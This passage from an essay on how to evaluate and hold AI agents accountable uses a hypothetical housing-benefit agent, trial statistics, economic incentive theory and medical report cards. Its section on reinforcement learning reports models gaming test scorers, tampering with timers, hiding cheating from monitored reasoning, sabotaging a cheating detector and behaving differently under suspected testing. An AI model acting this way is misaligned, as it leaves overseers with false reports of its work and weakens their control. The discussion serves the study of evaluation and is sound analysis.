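The men's view was understandable, because they remembered a friendly adult who had spent years helping them and couldn't see how their lives would have gone without him. The housing tenants are in the same position, because a tenant who gets the money can't tell whether a caseworker would also have got it for them.

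Approval is still informative because tenants know better than anyone whether the agent was rude or confusing. Decent treatment also matters for its own sake. Complaints are more useful than praise. If a tenant reports that the agent rejected her payslip because it was in Spanish, the office can check the log that afternoon.

### The tenants an average leaves out

A gain of 40 payments per thousand tenants could mean that the agent helped 40 people and harmed nobody. It could also mean that the agent got payments for 140 people who wouldn't have been paid with a caseworker's help, but failed to get them for 100 others who would have. The trial can't show which happened, because each tenant gets only one kind of help. In theory, a caseworker could have got the money for all 380 tenants who went unpaid with the agent.

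The office can learn more by comparing similar tenants. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 tenants in each group have trouble reading English:

| Share of tenants who got the money | Agent | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| 800 who read English easily | 66% | 59% |
| 200 who don't | 46% | 54% |
| All 1,000 | 62% | 58% |

The agent had an overall gain of 4 points but an apparent loss of 8 points for the second group. With only 200 tenants on each side, the interval for that loss runs from about 18 points worse to 2 points better. The office can't be sure the loss is real, but it has a good reason to recruit more of these tenants into the next trial. If the loss is real, the office could send these tenants to caseworkers and everyone else to the agent. About 636 in every thousand would then get the money, more than with either service alone.

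The office should decide which groups to compare before it looks at the results. If it checks twenty groups afterwards, chance alone will probably make one of them look harmed.

### Whose benefit counts?

So far, the trial has counted only what happened to tenants. The contractor might care more about its fee per closed ticket, and the housing office about what it spends. All three could benefit from the same agent, but a single combined score would let a large saving for the contractor outweigh a tenant losing their flat. It is safer to report the results for each party separately and let the office explain any trade-off it makes between them.

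The tenants' results should come first because the service exists for them, but those results should count only up to what the tenants are entitled to. An agent that forged payslips for people who didn't qualify would make those people better off at the expense of everyone who pays for the scheme. Counting every payment as a success would reward the forgery.

A less obvious conflict can arise between tenants. Suppose the office has enough money for only 1,200 of the 2,000 claims and pays valid claims in the order they arrive. Without the agent, 600 tenants in each group would be paid. With it, the agent's tenants reach the front of the queue more often, so 620 of them are paid and only 580 of the others are. The trial shows the same gain of 4 points, but the agent has only moved 20 payments from one group to the other, leaving the total unchanged.

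To find this out, the city could choose some housing offices at random to use the agent, then count all the payments at every office. Randomising tenants wouldn't work, because the agent affects both the tenants assigned to it and those who aren't. The city would need many offices for a precise answer, because with only a few, one busy office with a strict manager could distort the comparison.

An agent may also affect people who don't use it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, Claude often judged people who weren't there, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. A user who leaves that partner might be happier, but the partner has lost a relationship because of a description he had no chance to correct. The study's measures concern only the user, so they would not include that loss.

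Medicines raise the same problem. A patient may be pleased with an antibiotic he didn't need, and the clinic may be pleased to keep a customer, while resistant bacteria spread to other people. Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the group with the tool, and running the model cost about 4 cents. This is encouraging and saves money for whoever pays the bill, but it doesn't show that doctors prescribed antibiotics more appropriately. Among patients with a fever, the researchers found no clear difference in correct use.

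### Results that take years

Researchers checked on the Cambridge-Somerville boys in 1948 and 1956 and found no measurable effect on offending, so an evaluator who stopped there would have called the programme harmless. McCord's follow-up found harm partly because it came later and partly because it covered health, work and early death as well as crime.

Few AI agents will stay in use long enough for a follow-up like that. The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared about a year later. By then, developers had released much better models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a snapshot of one system at one time, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

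The housing office could keep the list of who was assigned to which group and check eviction records every year or so, which costs very little once the trial exists. It could also look for an early sign that predicts evictions. If, in the past, tenants who got the money before their rent was due were much less likely to lose their flats, the office can use prompt payment as a provisional measure.

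An early indicator is useful only while it tracks the outcome people care about. If the agent got claims paid faster by requesting less than tenants were owed, prompt payments and evictions might both rise. Once contractors know what the office is counting, they also have a reason to raise that number even when doing so doesn't help tenants.

### When there can be no control group

Random assignment requires participants who will accept either assignment. METR lost many of those participants when it tried to repeat its developer trial. METR (2026) explained in a February update that the new trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

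| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| The same people who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The new figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

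METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes a little further and describes the data as suggesting a "material acceleration". That is plausible given who refused to take part, but both new intervals include zero change. The people who refused have strong opinions about AI's value, and the earlier trial is a good reason not to rely on their opinions alone.

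Sometimes random assignment is possible but wrong. If an office already knows that one kind of help works much better, it shouldn't deny people that help to run a cleaner experiment. It also shouldn't send a tenant who faces eviction tomorrow to an untested agent. But if nobody knows which service is better, or there isn't enough help for everyone, a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of deciding who gets what.

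In Penda's first study, the tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so that researchers could compare the two groups. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing one of those clinicians, and the tool had raised several red alerts that nobody saw. An infant in the group with access also died, early in the rollout, when clinicians couldn't reliably see the alerts. These deaths suggest that researchers should agree in advance on what would make them stop a trial, and that somebody should read silent alerts quickly enough to act on the dangerous ones. They don't prove that it was wrong to run the trial, because nobody knew beforehand whether the tool would help.

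#### Comparisons that nobody has to refuse

An office can make a fair comparison without forbidding anyone to use the agent. Suppose it sends a random half of its tenants an invitation to try it. Among those invited, 60% use the agent and 59.6% get the money. Among the rest, 20% find the agent on their own and 58% get the money. The invitation raised use by 40 points and payment by 1.6 points, so the estimated gain for the tenants it persuaded is

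$$\frac{59.6 - 58}{60 - 20} = 4\%$$

or 4 points per tenant. This assumes that the invitation affects payment only by getting people to use the agent. If the letter also reminded tenants of the deadline, the estimate would be too high. It would also take a much larger trial than a straightforward comparison, because most tenants behave the same way with or without the letter.

If every tenant must eventually get access to the agent, the city can introduce it at one office at a time, in random order, and use the offices still waiting as the comparison group.

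If randomising isn't possible, the office can compare its change over time with a similar office's. Suppose the share of tenants who get the money rises from 55% to 62% at an office that adopts the agent, and from 54% to 58% at a similar office that doesn't. The first share rose by 7 points and the second by 4, so the agent may have added 3. This is better evidence than the first office's rise alone, but it assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the agent. That could be wrong if, for example, either office got a new manager. The assumption is more plausible if the two shares rose and fell together for several years beforehand.

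METR is considering other replacements for its trial. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also set everyone the same tasks, so that developers can't hold back the ones that suit AI best, although those tasks may not resemble real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from choosing between tasks, but would make the keenest users of AI even less likely to sign up.

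## How each kind of accountability changes behaviour

A careful trial can show how much an agent helped tenants this year, but the contractor will see the results too. Before the housing office adopts a measure, it has to consider how people will respond once they know the office is using it to judge agents.

### Which evidence should affect pay?

Suppose the contractor employs human caseworkers and wants to reward the careful ones, but can't watch them work. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked which evidence an employer in this position should use to set pay. His answer, which economists call the *informativeness principle*, is that a new piece of evidence improves the contract if and only if it reveals something about what the worker did that the existing evidence doesn't.

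Here is an example with made-up numbers. A careful caseworker sends in a complete file 90% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. The office pays 90% of complete claims and 20% of incomplete ones, whoever prepared them. If the contractor sees only the payments, they are useful evidence, because a refusal is about three times as likely after careless work (52%) as after careful work (17%). Now let the contractor see the files as well:

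| What the contractor sees | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file, paid | 81% | 36% | 2.25 |
| Complete file, refused | 9% | 4% | 2.25 |
| Incomplete file, paid | 2% | 12% | 0.17 |
| Incomplete file, refused | 8% | 48% | 0.17 |

The ratio shows how strongly the evidence points to care, and it depends only on the file. With *c* for the file, *p* for the payment and *e* for the caseworker's effort,

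$$P(c, p \mid e) = P(c \mid e) \times P(p \mid c)$$

Effort doesn't appear in the last term, so once the contractor has seen the file, the payment adds no information about effort. The contractor should therefore pay its caseworkers for complete files and ignore the results. If it paid for results, caseworkers could lose income because they met a strict clerk, and they would want higher wages in return for that risk.

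Files rarely record everything, though. If a caseworker should also check that the payslips cover the right months, and the contractor can't see whether he did, a refusal again provides some evidence of whether he did. Holmström proved that even very noisy evidence has some value, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. The principle can therefore support judging by conduct, results or both, depending on what each reveals.

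Insurance is a case in between. An insurer can't see whether a householder locked the door. If locks affect only the chance of a break-in, a burglary is some evidence that he left it unlocked, but the value of the stolen goods is not. The best policy then charges him a fixed sum after any burglary, even one that was just bad luck, and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

In the model, the employer already knows that the worker will be careful, because it has chosen a contract that makes care worth his while. It still cuts his pay after bad results, since he would otherwise have no reason to be careful. Holmström (2016) describes this odd feature in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The pay cut makes sense only as an incentive and would be indefensible as a way to assign blame.

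The principle also assumes that the worker dislikes both effort and risk. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *The Generalized Informativeness Principle*, show that the original version can fail when a common mathematical shortcut is invalid. The shortcut is to check only whether the worker would gain from slightly more or less effort. Their amended version holds in nearly all cases without the shortcut.

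Holmström himself now thinks that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives. As a young planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, he collected data for a model that would advise managers on which factories to invest in. People at the factories wanted to know what numbers to give him so that their plans would be funded. He also mentions the managers at Wells Fargo who sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. A caseworker who earns a large bonus for complete files may likewise stop explaining anything to tenants, because explanations don't show up in the file.

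### The surveyor who ignored his hunch

Extra evidence can do harm even when no bonus depends on it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) considers experts who want to seem capable and who know something their clients don't. The clients can't tie pay to performance, but they can form an opinion of the experts and decide whether to hire them again.

Prat's abstract numerical example could describe a surveyor who tells a city whether buildings are safe. Half the buildings are unsafe, and half of all surveyors are able. An able surveyor always gets a bad feeling about an unsafe building, but is equally likely to get a good or bad feeling about a safe one. A weak surveyor is equally likely to get either feeling about any building. Nobody, including the surveyor himself, knows whether he is able or weak.

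A surveyor who reports his honest feeling will be right about 75% of unsafe buildings and 50% of safe ones, taking both kinds of surveyor together:

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

If the city learns only whether he was right, a correct report raises the chance that he is able from 50% to 60%, and a mistake lowers it to 40%. He looks best by being right as often as possible, so he reports what he feels.

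Now suppose the city also sees what he reported. If it expects honest reports, it will estimate the chance that he is able as follows:

| | Building is unsafe | Building is safe |
|---|---|---|
| He reported "unsafe" | 67% | 50% |
| He reported "safe" | 0% | 50% |

Reporting "unsafe" never makes the surveyor look worse and may make him look much better, so he will report it even when the building feels fine to him. The city will work this out and stop learning anything from his reports. It will be right only half the time and will no longer be able to tell good surveyors from bad ones.

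Being watched by a client can lead experts to report dishonestly when one answer is much better evidence of talent than the other. If able surveyors raised false alarms about no more than a quarter of safe buildings, surveyors would still report honestly, and seeing the reports would help the city choose whom to hire.

Prat finds some support for the model in a comparison of US investment funds. Professional investors discuss strategy directly with pension-fund managers, while mutual-fund investors mostly look at returns, yet the pension funds did worse. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways. He also notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, releases internal papers only after the government has carried out the decision. The model supports this delay, because only the fear of visible failure keeps experts from conforming.

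Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting the client see the consequences can also backfire. It may push an expert towards the answer most likely to be correct, which hurts the client if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If 90% of the city's buildings were safe, a surveyor who wanted a good record might call a doubtful one safe, even though missing a dangerous building is far worse than inspecting a sound one twice.

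Holmström finds that more information about a worker never hurts the employer, while Prat finds that it can. The findings are compatible because Holmström's employer promises in advance how it will use the information, and can promise to ignore it, whereas Prat's client can make no such promise. Once the city has read the report, it can't help drawing conclusions about the surveyor, and he knows that it will. The housing office can make such a promise only in part. It can put its rules for fines in a contract, but the officials who decide on renewal will remember whatever they have read.

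### What happened when people had to answer for their work

Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, where people must justify how they made a decision, from *outcome accountability*, where they answer only for how it turned out. Most early experiments favoured process accountability. In one of the best known, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain their methods gave more accurate probabilities, while outcome accountability mainly added noise. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which tells him what you want but not how to do it.

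The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability consistently helped when each clue added to the total, as when a caseworker adds up a tenant's income. It gave no advantage when the clues interacted, as when a gap in employment is harmless for a student but a warning sign for someone else. The researchers think that having to explain yourself helps you use rules but doesn't help you judge by remembering similar cases.

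De Langhe and colleagues' summary claims only that the advantage of process accountability disappeared on complex tasks, but others have read more into the result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that outcome accountability improved performance on those tasks. ERIM's *Contingencies* (2011), published by de Langhe's own research institute, concludes that firms are justified in judging managers by outcomes because most business problems are complex. A later experiment, in Hoffmann and colleagues' *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no advantage for process accountability on simple tasks either. People who had to explain some of their judgements were less confident in those but no more accurate.

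Patil and colleagues also point out two problems with many of the laboratory studies. Researchers often didn't tell people under process accountability what a good process was, so they had to think broadly to be safe. Office workers with a known checklist could just follow it. People under process accountability also usually expected an interview about their thinking, while many under outcome accountability got only a score or a bonus, so some of the benefit of process accountability may have come from feeling respected.

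#### Ten months of forecasts

A much longer experiment avoided some of these problems. In a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, 1,850 people forecast world events between August 2014 and June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organisers trained the forecasters in good practice, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

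Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of people's written explanations, and half from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The organisers then averaged each group's forecasts and measured the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Group | Error of the averaged forecast | Explanations that led a reader to change a forecast |
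|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The gap in error between the outcome and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. On a question with two possible answers, this is roughly the difference between assigning the right answer a probability of 63% and assigning it 59%. The gap between the hybrid and process groups was 0.15 standard deviations. For individual forecasters rather than averages, the outcome group's advantage over the process group was smaller and disappeared on one of the two measures of accuracy. The advantage was larger for questions that came later in the year, which suggests people were learning from their results.

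The explanations written under process accountability persuaded more readers. But when readers changed their forecasts, the average improvement was about the same whichever group the explanation came from, and they moved in the right direction 85% of the time.

A comparison group that was not held accountable for anything did much worse than the outcome group. Its error was 0.41, and the gap between the two groups was 0.49 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the three main groups, because the organisers did not randomly assign people to this comparison and the comparison group received no training. Training seemed to make little difference elsewhere in the experiment, so accountability may still explain much of the gap.

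In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods made better forecasts. The process group had the strongest incentive to use them and still came last. Good forecasters may use these methods because they are already thinking hard about the question, and rewarding the methods doesn't necessarily make people think harder. Similarly, if careful agents in the housing office happen to write long notes, a contractor that learns this can make a careless agent write long notes too.

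The tournament gave outcome accountability nearly ideal conditions. Results were frequent and clear, and forecasters couldn't influence the events they predicted, such as a North Korean missile launch. In ordinary organisations, people can often change the number they are judged on. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes managers at the food company Heinz who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They delivered steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, which cost the company money. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that process rules can turn into rituals, with analysts spending their effort on convincing superiors that they are rigorous.

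### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Hospitals have long had this problem. In 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging medical care by its *structure* (such as staff and equipment), its *process* (what doctors and nurses do) and its *outcome* (what happens to patients). Outcomes matter most to patients, but they depend heavily on how sick the patients already were. Information about process is often easier to act on. If a hospital learns that its nurses forget a certain test, it knows what to change, whereas a high death rate shows only that something may be wrong.

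Suppose an average surgeon loses 1% of low-risk heart surgery patients and 10% of high-risk ones. Surgeon A operates on 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients, and 4 die. Surgeon B operates on 20 low-risk and 80 high-risk patients, and 7 die. B's death rate is higher, but an average surgeon would be expected to lose 2.8 of A's patients and 8.2 of B's. A therefore had about 1.4 times the expected number of deaths, and B had about 0.85 times.

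New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' risk, in the early 1990s. But a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment formula leaves out. If the formula gives a frail patient a 10% chance of dying and the surgeon can see that it is really 20%, refusing to operate will improve the surgeon's rating.

David Dranove and three colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards came out. Bypass surgery went to healthier patients on average than before, which suggests surgeons and hospitals were avoiding sicker ones. The number of operations and costs both rose, and sicker patients did worse. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

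Doctors had reported something similar in a Pennsylvania survey, where 63% of heart surgeons admitted that they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. But the evidence is mixed. Adjusted death rates in New York fell substantially after the state began collecting and publishing them, and another study of elderly patients there found no sign that they had lost access to surgery. Some hospitals may have improved while others became choosier about whom they treated, and either change could lower the published death rate.

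Process measures have gone wrong in medicine too. US hospitals once had to report how many pneumonia patients got antibiotics within four hours of arrival. This gave doctors a reason to prescribe the drugs before they were sure of the diagnosis, and some patients who turned out not to have pneumonia received them. The authorities relaxed the time limit and eventually dropped the measure.

A surgeon's rating doesn't include the people he declined to treat, and a contractor could take advantage of a similar omission by sending tenants with complicated incomes back to the city's caseworkers. The agent's success rate would rise even though the agent hadn't improved. The office could prevent this by counting every tenant it originally sent to the contractor, as it would in a trial.

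### When the agent can reach the scoreboard

Developers train many AI agents by *reinforcement learning*. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is a very strong form of outcome accountability, since an agent may go through millions of attempts and only the score shapes what it learns.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model to write code that had to pass automatic tests. The model learned to sometimes make a program quit before the tests ran, which the scorer counted as a pass. This trick spread to most of the training tasks before the developers fixed the fault. The paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, also reports an attempt to stop cheating by penalising the model for writing about it in its reasoning. With enough of this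 training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The penalty was a kind of process accountability, but it covered only the written reasoning and not what the model did to the tests.

Released models have behaved the same way. METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. For example, it might tamper with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. On a larger set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR thinks the difference arose mostly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The organisers of the forecasting tournament guarded against this kind of problem by telling forecasters roughly how the process score worked but not exactly which habits it counted.

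Learning to cheat on tests may make an agent misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When it worked on code for a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Because the researchers supplied the documents, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover the tricks by itself. The Hugging Face agents' interest in their scorer in 2026 suggests that the problem persists.

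The main alternative is to reward steps that a supervisor approves of. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *MONA* (2025). In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing its own tests, it learned to write easy ones. They then had a supervisor judge the quality of the tests, and the reward for writing them no longer depended on whether the program passed. The model no longer had a reason to write easy tests, and it didn't learn to.

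This protection also makes it harder for a model to learn plans that are better than its supervisor expects, because the model isn't rewarded for how its plans turn out. The forecasters under process accountability may have had a milder version of the same problem, since nobody rewarded them for departing from the guidelines and being right.

Rewarding steps can also improve the reasoning behind correct answers. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that models trained only on final answers to school maths problems got about as many right as models trained on each step. But sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned substitute for it. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14% in the best earlier work. Similarly, a customer-service agent that reaches the right refund by misreading the policy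 may get the next one wrong.

If another model scores the steps, the agent may learn to take steps that score well but aren't good. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed step-by-step scoring among its failed experiments when it described the training of its R1 model in 2025. Its reasons included this kind of gaming and the difficulty of defining a step and judging whether one was correct. Step scoring therefore works best when the scorer can recognise good steps it hasn't seen before.

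### Getting paid for a customer's silence

Firms that sell customer-service agents increasingly charge by results. In 2025, the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolved. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or if the customer left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help, which Intercom called an *assumed resolution*.

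Silence often means the problem is solved, because people rarely thank a chatbot, but it can also mean the customer gave up or phoned instead. The passenger in Cao and colleagues' tests who got the wrong departure time had no reason to ask for more help, so his conversation would count as resolved.

Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. In 400 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 250 the customer goes quiet, and in 350 a human takes over. The bill is

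$$(400 + 250) \times \$0.99 = \$643.50$$

If 100 of the quiet customers had given up, the buyer paid $99 for nothing. The vendor would lose money if its agent asked those customers whether they still needed help, because some would say yes and go on to a human. It would earn more by making the human hard to find. That doesn't mean Intercom does either, and a vendor that annoyed customers might lose its contracts, but only if the buyer noticed the problem, which is hardest when customers leave quietly.

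Zendesk, a rival, used a stricter definition in 2025. After a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours, a language model checked whether the agent had dealt with the request. This check would flag a conversation that a customer left after an irrelevant answer. The model would need to look up the flight to detect that the passenger had been given the wrong departure time, and it couldn't establish that a promised refund had arrived.

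Charging per resolution may still be better than the alternatives. A vendor that charges per conversation gets paid even when its agent doesn't help, and one that charges per message earns more when its agent sends unnecessary messages. The simplest improvement would be to find out what happened to some of the quiet customers. If the buyer phoned 50 of the 250 and found that 30 had got what they needed, it could pay for 60% of the quiet conversations, or 150. The bill would fall to $544.50, and the vendor would no longer gain from customers who gave up. An estimate based on 50 calls would be rough, but the errors should even out over several months.

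In the housing office, the silent customer is the tenant who stops replying to requests for payslips. The contractor could record that tenant's ticket as resolved while the tenant still qualified for the money. The office does not have to rely on silence, because its own records show whether it paid.

### Programs, people and firms

Some findings about people depend on feelings that a program may not have. If process accountability helped in the laboratory because it made people feel respected or calmed their nerves, there is little reason to expect it to help with an AI agent. The employer in Holmström's model tries to keep luck out of a worker's pay mainly because workers need higher wages for carrying risk, but a program does not need this extra pay.

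Luck can still spoil an agent's training. Suppose clerks in a city pay 95% of complete claims and 90% of incomplete ones, and a developer rewards the agent whenever a claim succeeds. Attaching the payslips raises the chance of a reward by only 5 percentage points, so the agent may take a long time to learn to do it. If attaching them takes even a little extra effort, and the training also penalises that effort, the agent may learn to leave them out. Rewarding complete files would teach it much faster. The informativeness principle is good advice here for a different reason, because the file is the clearest evidence of what the agent did.

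Prat's argument applies most directly to the contractor, which wants to look competent when its contract comes up for renewal. If officials read the logs and expect a good agent to ask for many documents, the contractor will make the agent ask for them, even when a tenant's case doesn't require them. A model can also pick up the surveyor's habit if developers train it on people's ratings. People who rate an answer before learning whether it was right tend to prefer the answer they expected, and training will make such answers more common.

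An agent already in service often learns nothing from a bad review. A human caseworker who hears that an auditor is coming next month can start being careful today, but the housing agent will go on as before unless someone changes its instructions or retrains it. It might also behave differently if it found a note about the audit in its files, as some models do when they suspect a test. A threat of a fine therefore has to reach someone who can change the agent.

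The experience of surgeons and of managers at Heinz largely carries over to firms, which also want money and a good reputation and can often choose their cases. But a firm can end up with an agent that games a measure even if nobody there wants one. Suppose the contractor tries ten versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one that closes the most tickets. A version that happens to discourage tenants with difficult claims may well be the one it keeps. This can happen without the contractor telling the agent to put tenants off, or the agent working out that doing so would close more tickets. The contractor would find out only if it checked what had happened to the tenants who stopped writing.
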